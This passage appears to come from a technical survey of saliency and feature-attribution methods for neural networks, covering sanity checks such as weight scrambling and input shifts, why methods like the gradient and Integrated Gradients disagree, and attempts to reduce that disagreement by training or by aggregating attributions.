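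$$Cv = (\gamma^\top v)\, c$$

The signal only changes the length of $c$, and software rescales the map before displaying it. In a standard image network, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were almost identical.

Of the eight methods of this type that Sixt and colleagues list, only DeepLIFT passed the weight-scrambling test. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative contributions mix as it works backward through the network. When the researchers removed the mixing, DeepLIFT failed too, which is good evidence that the lack of mixing causes the failures.

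Other researchers had already noticed that these maps barely depend on the category and had proposed extensions to fix this. Contrastive LRP, for example, subtracts a map for all the other categories from the map for the chosen one. This makes the maps for different categories differ, but Sixt and colleagues show that the product of matrices still collapses in the same way, so the defect remains.

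### Integrated Gradients and gradient times input

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In both methods' maps of a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird was still visible after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of Inception v3. The rank correlation of the absolute scores also stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers.

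An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), concluded that networks with random weights give similar explanations to trained ones. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan had helped to invent. They traced the method's apparent failure to two choices in the analysis of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset.

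The first choice was to include black pixels. Nearly 80 percent of a typical MNIST image is black, and these pixels score zero in any network when the reference input is black. They therefore tie for last in both rankings, which pushes the correlation of the absolute scores towards 1. When Sundararajan and Taly left them out, the correlation dropped to about 0.4.

The second choice was to discard the signs. Both methods multiply by the input, or by its distance from the reference. A pixel's score is roughly $x_i g_i$ before scrambling and $x_i r_i$ after, where $r_i$ is random. The signs of $g_i$ and $r_i$ are unrelated, so the signed correlation is about zero. But the absolute values $|x_i||g_i|$ and $|x_i||r_i|$ share the factor $|x_i|$, so bright pixels tend to rank high in both. Sundararajan and Taly multiplied images of digits by random vectors and found an average correlation of 0.424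 between the absolute values, almost exactly the level at which the real maps had settled.

Adebayo and colleagues took up these points in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which reports both versions of the correlation and includes a similar experiment with random vectors. By then the two groups agreed on most of the facts. The signed scores from Integrated Gradients respond to the model, but a heatmap of their absolute values mostly shows the input. Using separate colours for positive and negative scores helps only partly. Adebayo and colleagues found that digits remained clearly visible in coloured maps from a network trained on shuffled labels, and thought an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

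In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) likewise found that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map. They also ran the tests on text and report that the conclusions for images do not transfer directly, so a method that fails on images may still be usable on text.

### Shifting the input

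Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, proposed a test in which the attribution should stay the same. They add a constant $m$ to every input and change the bias $b$ of each first-layer unit to cancel it:

$$w^\top (x+m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b$$

The two networks are identical after this step, so the second network gives every shifted image the same output as the first network gives the original. The gradients are also equal. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should return the same attribution for both images.

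In one test, researchers trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then shifted the values to run from −1 to 0. The maps from the gradient and guided backpropagation stayed the same, but those from gradient times input changed. For example, suppose the score rises by 2 for each unit of a pixel's brightness. If the pixel is black, gradient times input gives it $0 \times 2 = 0$ in the first encoding and $-1 \times 2 = -2$ in the second.

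For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on the reference input. With a black image as the reference, the map stayed the same, because the value for black shifted from 0 to −1 along with all the other pixel values. With a reference of zero, the map changed. The researchers then chose a shift in the shape of a hand-drawn cat, small enough to leave the digit visible. With this shift, the maps from gradient times input and from Integrated Gradients, with either reference, showed a cat as the explanation for a digit.

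Integrated Gradients can pass the cat test if the reference input is shifted along with the data. The second network cancels the cat, so for that network an empty picture is a black image with the cat added. If the reference receives the same shift, $x - x'$ and the whole path stay the same, and so does the attribution. The first experiment has a similar problem. Zero means black in one encoding and white in the other, so the two maps come from comparing the digit with different pictures. Kindermans and colleagues accept that normalising the data to undo the shift would fix many of the methods, but they doubt that this works for every transformation. The test is strong evidence that people need to choose the reference carefully, but weaker evidence against methods that use one.

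SmoothGrad gave the same test result as its parent method in every case. Its maps stayed the same when the researchers applied it to the gradient but changed when they applied it to gradient times input, so averaging over noisy copies does not repair this kind of fault.

| Method | Map after scrambling the weights | Map after a constant shift of the input |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Stays the same |
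| Grad-CAM | Changes | Not tested |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Stays the same |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changes | Not tested |
| Gradient times input | Signs change, outline remains | Changes |
| Integrated Gradients | Signs change, outline remains | Depends on the reference input |

A method should have "changes" in the first column and "stays the same" in the second. Guided backpropagation passes only the shift test, and gradient times input does better on the weight test if one counts the signs. Someone who relied on a single test would therefore discard different methods depending on the test.

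### Objections to the randomization tests

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of task distorts the results. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network should use the digit, and a random network may respond to it because nothing else is there. The two networks' maps can then match even if the method depends on the model. ImageNet photographs, which usually show one centred object, may cause the same problem.

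Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct map differs from what a random network would highlight. In one, each image was a pair of small photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, and only the photograph from the first group of categories determined the label. They fine-tuned a network until it reached about 77 percent accuracy. Its guided backpropagation maps highlighted only the espresso, while those of a random network highlighted both photographs. The ordinary gradient gave the same result. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that these tests give no reason to prefer the gradient to guided backpropagation.

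This shows that guided backpropagation depends at least partly on the model, though the evidence consists mainly of example maps. But it does not refute the objection from Nie and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues. The fine-tuned network never had to recognise the baboon, so it could learn to suppress the baboon in its earlier layers, which do affect guided backpropagation. A harder case is determining which of two objects supports a given category when the network recognises both. That depends on the last layers, and the theory predicts that guided backpropagation will give nearly the same map for both categories.

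Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle that an explanation must depend on the model, but they worry that the tests may be too weak to distinguish between the methods once the task is chosen properly.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, object to the tests' similarity measures and the order in which the tests scramble the layers. Several of them had helped develop LRP, a method the tests had ruled out. They found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly when the weights were scrambled but clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients on a removal test, which measures how far the output falls as the highest-scored regions are removed.

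Part of their explanation is that the similarity measures reward noise. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the scores within a patch of the two maps, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is close to zero and they get an almost perfect score. A gradient map is noisy to begin with. When it changes after scrambling, the measure cannot separate a response to the model from the noise.

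*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents an altered version of gradient times input whose maps change much more when the network's weights are scrambled. In a network trained on randomized data, the outline of a digit 3 was still visible with the original method but disappeared with the extension. The extension does better on these tests, but this does not establish that its maps of the trained network are more faithful.

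Binder and colleagues also argue that scrambling from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the untouched lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the output cannot depend on it, so a faithful map should give the grass a score near zero before and after scrambling. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay dominant. They prove that if one group of units is ten times as active as another of the same size, random weights give the weaker group the larger contribution only about 3 percent of the time. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When they scrambled one such layer, the category scores changed so little that a faithful map should have stayed nearly the same.

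These arguments are convincing against ranking methods by how much their maps change when the network is scrambled. They are a weaker defense of methods that give almost the same map for a cat and a dog in an unscrambled network, because that result doesn't depend on layer order or noise. Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether scrambling has any effect.

### The revised tests

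Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the weight-scrambling test in two ways. The smooth version averages each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them, and scrambles the layers from the bottom up. This made the gradient-based methods look worse and hardly affected guided backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise explains at most part of the original result. The smooth version is also poorly suited to testing SmoothGrad, because it applies the same averaging to the parent method, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

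The efficient version scrambles the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat{a}) - \xi(a)}{\xi(a)}$$

Here $a$ is the original map, $\hat{a}$ is the map after scrambling, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores. The entropy is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins. A faithful method should give a positive value. The rankings changed a lot, and guided backpropagation moved above the gradient and SmoothGrad. But this version never compares the two maps directly, so a method could highlight entirely different pixels after scrambling and still get a value of zero if the spread of its scores stayed the same.

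Hedström and colleagues included random attributions, which should rank last, as a control. These scored lower under the revised tests than under the original, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked slightly below them. The researchers also rated the reliability of the tests by checking whether scores stay stable under small disturbances and react to large ones. In all 16 comparisons, one of the revised tests had the highest average reliability score, but many differences were small, and no test scored above 0.74 out of 1. The revised tests are probably better than the original, but not reliable enough to justify fine-grained rankings of saliency methods.

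In the experiments, every saliency method's output changed to some degree when the network's weights changed, so the test did not rule out any of them, including guided backpropagation, when used as a yes-or-no check on the whole network.

### What passing and failing justify

Failing a test justifies rejecting a method for questions that depend on what the test scrambled. A method that gives the same map whatever the last layer contains cannot show why the network chose one category over another. It may still be useful for other purposes, and Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local details may be enough to predict the disease and the data contain little conflicting evidence. Similar maps from the original and scrambled networks also don't prove that a method never depends on the model, because both networks may respond to the same pixels.

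Passing the test justifies a much weaker conclusion, because random noise also passes. Papers that introduce new methods sometimes claim more. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier with its own saliency maps and runs the original test, comparing maps by the rank correlation of their absolute scores. It finds little similarity after scrambling the weights and says this suggests that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

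Ruling out the methods that fail these tests also leaves most of the measured disagreement unexplained. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, none of which is among those that Sixt and colleagues found to ignore the later layers. Sixt and colleagues argue that methods that use the true gradient or treat the model as a black box cannot have this defect. The gradient and Integrated Gradients ranked the features of COMPAS defendants very differently, but both respond to scrambled weights when the comparison includes the signs of the attributions, so neither test justifies discarding one in favour of the other.

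## The view that the methods answer different questions

The gradient and Integrated Gradients can rank a defendant's features differently without either being wrong, because they compute different quantities. The gradient is a rate of change at the input, while Integrated Gradients divides the difference between two outputs among the features. They differ much as a car's speed differs from the distance it has travelled. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that when two saliency methods start from different mathematical choices, a disagreement between them reflects those choices and not the model.

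### Two worked examples

Suppose a model adds one point to a risk score for each prior conviction and half a point for each missed court date. A defendant has two prior convictions, which is the average, and three missed court dates, compared with an average of one.

| Method | Convictions | Missed court dates | Meaning of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0.5 | Points added by one more |
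| Gradient times input | 2 | 1.5 | Points compared with having none |
| Integrated Gradients from the average | 0 | 1 | Points compared with the average defendant |

All six scores are correct. One more conviction would add a point, the two convictions account for two points of the total, and they do not set this defendant apart from the average. The gradient ranks convictions first, while Integrated Gradients ranks them last. We know everything about this model, so the disagreement cannot come from an error about how it works.

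The second example is the saturating function from earlier, $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$, at $x = 2$, where the gradient is 0. Integrated Gradients from a reference of 0 gives

$$(2-0)\int_0^1 \mathbf{1}[2\alpha < 1]\, d\alpha = 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$$

because the function rises along the first half of the path and is flat along the second. For SmoothGrad, the slope is 1 at noisy copies below 1 and 0 at the rest, so with noise of standard deviation 1 the average is

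$$P(2 + \epsilon < 1) = P(\epsilon < -1) \approx 0.16$$

A small change at 2 has no effect, raising the input from 0 to 2 adds 1 to the output, and the average slope around 2 is 0.16. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients both extend the gradient, but neither gives a better estimate of the slope at 2, which is exactly zero. So if an extension's scores differ from those of its parent method, the extension may have corrected an error, or it may measure something else.

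### Four groups of methods

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, sorted the methods for neural networks into four groups according to what they measure:

- Prediction-sensitive methods, such as the gradient and SmoothGrad, measure how strongly the output reacts to small changes in a feature.
- Fixed-reference methods, such as gradient times input and LRP, try to divide the output itself among the features. Their reference is built in and is usually zero.
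- Reference-based methods, such as Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, divide the difference between the output and the output for a reference that the user chooses.
- Shapley-based methods, such as DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients, average over many references from the data and so divide the difference from the average output.

They then simulated data for which they knew what each feature contributed:

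$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \varepsilon$$

Here $X_1$ and $X_2$ are normally distributed with variance 1 and means of 0 and 2, $X_3$ is uniform between −1 and 2, $X_4$ is 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. They trained a small ReLU network on 2,000 examples and explained its predictions for 1,000 others. The gradient gave $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_4$ each a score of about 1, whatever their values. The scores for $X_2$ centred on 2 with gradient times input and on 0 with Integrated Gradients using the feature averages as the baseline, as in the risk score example.

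In larger simulations with 12 features, Koenen and Wright correlated each feature's scores with its true contributions across 1,000 test cases. Correlations were consistently high for the Shapley-based methods, and for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with the averages as the reference. Gradient times input did well on linear effects but much worse on non-linear ones. The gradient and SmoothGrad had correlations around zero for continuous features. This is expected because a linear effect has the same slope in every case, while its contribution varies.

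The results changed when the task was to separate 10 features that affected the outcome from 10 that did not. On this task, the gradient was almost perfect for linear effects and categorical features, even with little training data. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with a single reference had significant weaknesses, probably because features close to their reference values score near zero. The Shapley-based methods were the most reliable overall. The gradient was among the worst methods on the earlier task and among the best on this one, which is good evidence that methods need to be judged by the quantity they compute.

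Koenen and Wright conclude that different references cause most of the disagreement. For their simulated data, one can see why. In an additive model, $f(x) = \sum_i g_i(x_i)$, Integrated Gradients gives feature $i$

$$a_i = g_i(x_i) - g_i(x'_i)$$

A new reference changes only the second term, so it shifts a feature's scores by the same amount in every case. This leaves the correlation across cases unchanged, but it can change the order of the features within a single case. So the high correlations do not mean that each method would give a defendant the same top three features. When Koenen and Wright repeated the COMPAS comparison, they also found that the rankings disagreed, although most methods not based on the plain gradient correlated well across defendants.

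They accept this consequence and advise against using the ranking for a single case to decide whether one feature matters more than another. But most of the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed wanted that ranking. The simulations also had no interactions or correlations between features. When features interact, changing the reference does more than shift the scores, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement on real data the choice of reference explains.

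### When methods should agree

This view can't explain a disagreement between two methods that compute the same quantity. Several such equivalences exist, but whether they hold depends on the network.

LRP passes each unit's score back to its inputs in proportion to what each input contributed. Koenen and Wright report that *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) showed that the basic version of LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input in ReLU networks. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) also finds that gradient times input is essentially the same as LRP-$\epsilon$, a version that adds a small constant to avoid division by zero.

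Sarpong and Commey add the condition that the network has no bias terms, the constants that a unit adds to its weighted inputs. Whether this condition is necessary depends on the exact LRP rule. Take a unit with weight 1, input 2 and bias 1, so its output is 3. Gradient times input gives the input a score of 2. LRP gives the same score, $3 \times 2/3 = 2$, if the rule counts the bias as one of the contributions, but $3 \times 2/2 = 3$ if it does not.

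More methods coincide in a ReLU network without biases. Doubling the input doubles the output, and the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input. Integrated Gradients from zero therefore equals gradient times input, as does DeepLIFT with its standard rule and a zero reference. Most networks have biases, so these methods can differ. For example, the function $\min(x,1)$ needs a bias, and at $x=2$ gradient times input gives 0 while Integrated Gradients gives 1.

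DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients give similar scores in many other networks too. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient of the whole network along a path, while DeepLIFT averages the gradient of each non-linear unit and multiplies these averages together, which is faster but not exactly equivalent. Ancona and colleagues found DeepLIFT a good approximation in most cases, but not in recurrent networks that multiply activations together. DeepLIFT's scores are designed to add up to the change in output, and in those networks they did not.

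In the study by Neely and colleagues, the two methods hardly agreed on DistilBERT. Multiplication may help explain this, since Transformers also multiply activations, but so does a BiLSTM, on which the same study found high agreement. Both methods are meant to divide the same difference in output, so their disagreement on DistilBERT is harder to explain by saying that they answer different questions.

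Some methods that look unrelated are equivalent. C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous data, adds random noise to the input and fits a linear model to the outputs. With enough samples, it gives the same scores as SmoothGrad, although it does not use gradients.

### Saliency methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend this idea to eight methods. They show that each method fits a simple model $g$ to the original model $f$ on altered copies of the input $x$:

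$$g^* = \arg\min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\ell(f, g, x, \xi)\big]$$

Here $\xi$ is a random alteration, and the loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ on the altered copy. In all eight methods $g$ is linear, and its weights are the attribution. The methods differ in which altered copies they use (the neighbourhood) and in whether $g$ must match the outputs of $f$ or its slopes.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What the linear model has to match |
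|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Copies with almost no noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Copies with random noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Copies with random noise | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | Copies faded very slightly towards zero | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | Copies faded by any amount towards zero | Slopes |
| Occlusion | Copies that single out one feature at a time | Outputs |
| LIME | Copies with some features removed, with more weight on those closest to the input | Outputs |
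| KernelSHAP | Copies with some features removed, with Shapley weights | Outputs |

A linear model has the same slopes $w$ everywhere, so the loss for SmoothGrad is the average of $\|\nabla f(x+\epsilon) - w\|^2$ over the noisy copies $x+\epsilon$. The mean minimises an average squared distance, so the best $w$ is the average gradient over those copies, which is SmoothGrad's output.

From this, Han and colleagues derive what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Take the linear model whose largest error over all inputs is as small as possible, and call that error $d$. However well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, its error reaches at least $d$ in some other neighbourhood. For $\min(x,1)$ between 0 and 2, the best line is $x/2 + 1/4$, whose largest error is 0.25, so $d = 0.25$. The line $y=1$ fits perfectly around $x=2$ but is off by 1 at $x=0$, and the line $y=x$ fits perfectly below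 $x=1$ but is off by 1 at $x=2$.

Han and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation without first naming a neighbourhood. The theorem only partly supports this, because the bad neighbourhood it guarantees may be one that no user cares about. One method could still beat another on every neighbourhood that matters in practice. If the original model is linear, $d$ is zero and a single explanation can be right everywhere.

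Their experiments show the effect on realistic data. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 demographic, economic and health features, then altered the features that each method ranked lowest. A good method should rank features low only if altering them hardly changes the prediction. When they set the features to zero, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP did best. When they added noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. They found the same pattern on a credit dataset. Which of two saliency methods does better can therefore depend on how the test alters the input.

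Han and colleagues list guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT among the methods that do not fit the framework. The framework therefore specifies no neighbourhood that could justify these methods, though this doesn't prove them wrong.

### Five choices and a four-step check

Sarpong and Commey propose a broader list of five choices, which also covers methods that do not fit a local approximation.

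| Choice | What it determines | Methods affected |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a feature to be absent | SHAP |
| Reference | What the input is compared with | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT |
| Path | Which inputs lie between the reference and the input | Integrated Gradients and its extensions |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby | LIME, Occlusion |
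| Conservation rule | What quantity the network passes back from layer to layer | LRP, DeepLIFT |

Attributions depend on the choice of reference. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1/2 from a reference of $(0,0)$. From $(1,0)$ it gives them 0 and 1, because only the second feature changes. The path from the reference to the input also matters. If the path from $(0,0)$ raises $x_1$ before $x_2$, $x_1$ has no effect while $x_2$ is still zero, so $x_2$ receives all the credit. If the two features are always equal in real data, the input $(1,0)$ never occurs, so a method that allows only realistic inputs has to define a feature's absence differently.

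Before concluding that two methods are in conflict, Sarpong and Commey recommend four steps:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output, such as the same category score, and that they divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare how the methods define absence and which references they use.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by running it again with a larger budget, for example more samples.
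4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps do not reveal a difference that could account for it.

Most of the comparisons on COMPAS would stop at the second step. Krishna and colleagues used the same network and features for every method and had largely removed the sampling error, but Integrated Gradients needs a reference and the gradient does not. By this standard, the low agreement between these two methods is not a conflict.

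The check is useful for finding out why two attributions differ, but it is a very strict definition of conflict. Two methods that pass the first three steps are nearly the same method, so few pairs will count as disagreeing. A user with two different lists of reasons for a loan denial would still have to choose between them.

### Different replacements within one method

The same problem can arise with a single method. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch trained a network on satellite radar images to label each pixel as water or background. They explained its predictions by replacing one patch at a time and measuring how far the predicted probability of water fell in the rest of the flooded area. They tried five replacements with the same network and method: the lowest value in the image, the average of the background, a value typical of the surrounding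 pixels, a patch from another image, and the patch's own pixels in random order.

Replacing patches with the lowest value mainly highlighted the background. Water looks dark on radar, so this replacement makes dry land look like water. Shuffling the pixels mostly highlighted the shoreline, because it destroys the boundary but keeps the brightness. In scenes with wide rivers, replacing patches with the background average gave water positive scores and the background negative ones, while shuffling gave the reverse. Patch size and shape also affected the maps. For example, a large square patch gives a narrow river and its banks a single score.

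These maps show the effects of different changes to the image, so they do not contradict each other. But they were not equally useful for finding the regions that the prediction depended on. Schlegel and Hänsch removed regions in order of their saliency scores and measured how well the network still detected the water, using the Dice score, where 1 is a perfect match. In the scenes with wide rivers, the Dice score fell to about 0.3 after they removed the top 30 percent ranked by the background-average map. With the lowest-value map, it stayed near 0.8 at first and dropped only after they had removed about 70 percent.

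The background average worked poorly in scenes with narrow or scattered water, where its maps often ranked the background above the water and the test results were almost as poor as with the lowest value. The evidence is also limited, because the test used only 44 images, divided into five groups, and itself required a replacement for the regions it altered. The researchers first tried adding noise, but the network labelled the altered regions as water, so they switched to the average of the opposite class. The results still show that a method can correctly measure what it is designed to measure and be a poor guide to what a user wants to know.

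### Whether users can choose the question

The main objection to this view is that users rarely know which question a method has answered and may have no reason to prefer one question over another. Sarpong and Commey themselves say that users rarely see the mathematical choices behind an attribution, so they propose a reporting checklist. The checklist would help a user understand why two explanations differ, but not decide which one to act on.

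Sometimes the user's purpose determines which method is suitable. A rejected loan applicant who wants to know why other people were successful needs a method that uses approved applicants as the reference. An applicant who wants to know whether a slightly higher income would have raised the score needs something like the gradient. But an engineer who asks which features the network relied on has not specified a reference or a neighbourhood, and this is the question people most often use these methods to answer.

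Even researchers who hold this view give conflicting advice. Han and colleagues argue that the explanation of a linear model should return its coefficients, so they recommend the gradient or SmoothGrad for continuous data, or a version of Integrated Gradients that does not multiply by the input. Koenen and Wright argue that the ideal score in a linear model is proportional to the coefficient times the feature's value, and they consider the gradient and SmoothGrad unsuitable for explaining contributions. For the two convictions in the risk score example, Han and colleagues would want a score of 1, while Koenen and Wright would accept 2, or 0 relative to the average. Both positions are reasonable, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either.

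Some of the choices also don't correspond to anything a user could want. For $\min(x,1)$ at $x=2$, SmoothGrad gives 0.02, 0.16 and 0.31 when the noise has standard deviation 0.5, 1 and 2, respectively. Each value is correct for its noise level, but a loan applicant has no reason to prefer one noise level over another.

Taken too far, the view could also be used to justify any method. An edge detector's output is a correct answer to the question of where the edges are, so the randomization tests are still necessary.

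Finally, a correct answer to a narrow question may reveal very little about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives an extreme case. If a user knows only that the model is some polynomial, then its output and gradient at one input do not limit how it classifies any finite set of other inputs. A rejected applicant who has the exact gradient for their own application could still be unable to tell how the model treats anyone else.

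## The view that disagreement should be reduced

A lender that turns down an applicant has to give one set of reasons, even if two saliency methods produce different ones. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) describes how conflicting explanations can lead users to lose trust and reject the whole system, and can let a dishonest lender pick whichever explanation makes an unfair decision look reasonable. Some researchers therefore treat disagreement as a fault and have tried to fix it by changing the model's training, merging several attributions into one, and explaining the model separately in regions where the methods give similar scores.

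### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained neural networks to predict accurately and also to receive similar attributions from two saliency methods. Their training minimises

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\big[\mu\, s + (1-\mu)\, p\big]$$

Here $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, $s$ and $p$ are the Spearman and Pearson correlations between the two attributions, $\mu$ sets the balance between these correlations, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to agreement. The paper prints a plus sign before the second term but describes that term as a measure of disagreement. Because training minimizes $L$, the correlations must be subtracted for training to increase agreement.

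The two methods were the gradient and Integrated Gradients, because this kind of training needs differentiable methods. On the California Housing dataset, with $\lambda = 0.5$, their pairwise rank agreement on test data rose from 87 to 96 percent. Agreement also rose between methods left out of the training. For SmoothGrad and LIME, it went from 56 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance, to 79 percent.

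| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, trained for agreement ($\lambda = 0.5$) | Accuracy, linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 79.1% | 79.0% | 74.4% |
| California Housing | 84.9% | 83.2% | 81.5% |
| Electricity | 81.3% | 80.1% | 73.3% |

On California Housing, the seemingly small loss in accuracy is about half of the network's lead over a linear model. When the researchers used only Pearson's correlation on this dataset, accuracy fell to 80.3 percent, below that of the linear model, which is much easier to explain.

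Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested whether the methods might agree only because their scores had become uninformative. They added as many random features as there were real ones and counted how often a random feature reached the top five. By chance this would happen about 98 percent of the time. For LIME on the Electricity data it happened 11.8 percent of the time with ordinary training and 9.1 percent with training for agreement. For SmoothGrad on Bank Marketing the figure dropped from 43.1 to 0.1 percent, but for SHAP on California Housing it rose from 8.7 to 20.4 percent. So the attributions still carry at least enough information to separate real features from noise, though the test doesn't check whether they rank the real features correctly.

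The new networks were also closer to linear, but that alone does not explain the agreement. Weight decay, a different training penalty, made networks similarly linear and hardly raised agreement. The risk score in the earlier example was perfectly linear, and the gradient and Integrated Gradients still ranked its features differently.

Training for agreement, as Jukić and colleagues did with penalties, produces a different model, so it does not help someone who has to explain a model already in use. The new model may rely on different features even if its accuracy is similar to the original's, since Thackshanaramana found that models that predict the same label often differ in their top features.

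Schwarzschild and colleagues reply that disagreement can become "a controllable model parameter", which a developer sets before deployment and trades against accuracy. This is a fair answer for a developer choosing between two networks that predict about equally well, because the explanations then describe the network people will use. But the developer still needs evidence that the explanations describe that network correctly, and the paper leaves open whether people would make better judgments with it.

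### Combining several attributions into one

SmoothGrad averages one method over noisy copies of an input. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, instead averaged different methods on the same input, after rescaling each map so that its scores sum to one. They assume that a true attribution $a^*$ exists. If $a_1, \dots, a_J$ are the attributions from $J$ methods and $\bar{a}$ is their average, then

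$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\|a_j - a^*\|^2 = \|\bar{a} - a^*\|^2 + \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\|a_j - \bar{a}\|^2$$

The last term is never negative, so the squared error of the average is at most the mean squared error of the methods.

Despite this guarantee, the average can be less accurate than one of the methods. Suppose the true score of a feature is 10 and two methods give it 10 and 4. Their squared errors are 0 and 36, with a mean of 18. Their average score of 7 has an error of 9, which is below that mean but worse than the error of the method that was right. Now suppose the methods give 4 and 6. They agree much better, but the error of their average is 25, only slightly below the mean of 26, because averaging cannot remove an error that both methods share. The equation also holds for any $a^*$, even one unrelated to the prediction, so it cannot show how close the methods are to the truth.

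Rieger and Hansen's other version divides each score by the standard deviation across methods, plus a constant, so features on which the methods disagree count for less. They tested both versions on five ImageNet networks by deleting image segments in order of their scores and measuring how quickly the output fell. The second version beat the best single method on every network, by between 0.1 and 3.4 points. Nearly all the single methods also beat an edge detector. However, the best single method on one network was guided backpropagation, which was also included in the average. Guided backpropagation barely depends on the network's last layers, so a method can score well on this test despite a serious flaw.

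Equal weights are hard to justify if some methods are worse than others. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, choose new weights for every prediction. To make the combined attribution more faithful, they minimise a measure called infidelity:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\Big(\sum_{i \in S} \hat{a}_i - \big(f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})\big)\Big)^2\Big], \qquad \hat{a} = \sum_j w_j a_j$$

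The weights $w_j$ are non-negative and sum to one. $S$ is a random region covering 20 percent of the image, and $x_{\setminus S}$ is the image with that region blurred. Infidelity is low if the scores in a region add up to the change in output when the region is blurred. The weights can be chosen to minimise infidelity, how much the map changes under small noise, or both.

Decker and colleagues prove the same kind of equation as Rieger and Hansen, but with a measurable quantity in place of the distance from an unknown truth. They also prove that if they estimate the weights from $m$ random trials, the gap to the best possible weights shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{m}$. In practice, they use 50 trials to set the weights and 200 new ones to test them.

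On ResNet-18, optimized weights gave an infidelity of 2.60, compared with 2.92 for the best single method and 2.93 for a plain average. The plain average was worse than the best single method on all five networks in this comparison, which is a reason not to average by default. Optimized weights did best on all five, and they also did well when the test replaced pixels in ways that were not used to set the weights.

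These results are good evidence that the procedure improves the measure it targets and some closely related ones. But optimizing for one measure can worsen another. When Decker and colleagues optimized for stability under noise, infidelity on ResNet-18 was 2.96, slightly worse than for SmoothGrad alone. Guided backpropagation was the most stable single method on three of the four networks where they tried it, so a method can score well on stability by ignoring part of the model. They concede that the combination may inherit a weakness shared by all the methods, and they recommend combining a diverse set of methods.

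The meaning of a combined score is also unclear. In the risk score example, averaging the gradient's score for convictions (1) with the Integrated Gradients score (0) gives 0.5, which is not the quantity that either method measures. In Decker and colleagues' experiments, the weights varied widely from image to image, so what the combined score measured also varied. They also took absolute values before combining the scores, so the result does not show whether a feature counted for or against the prediction.

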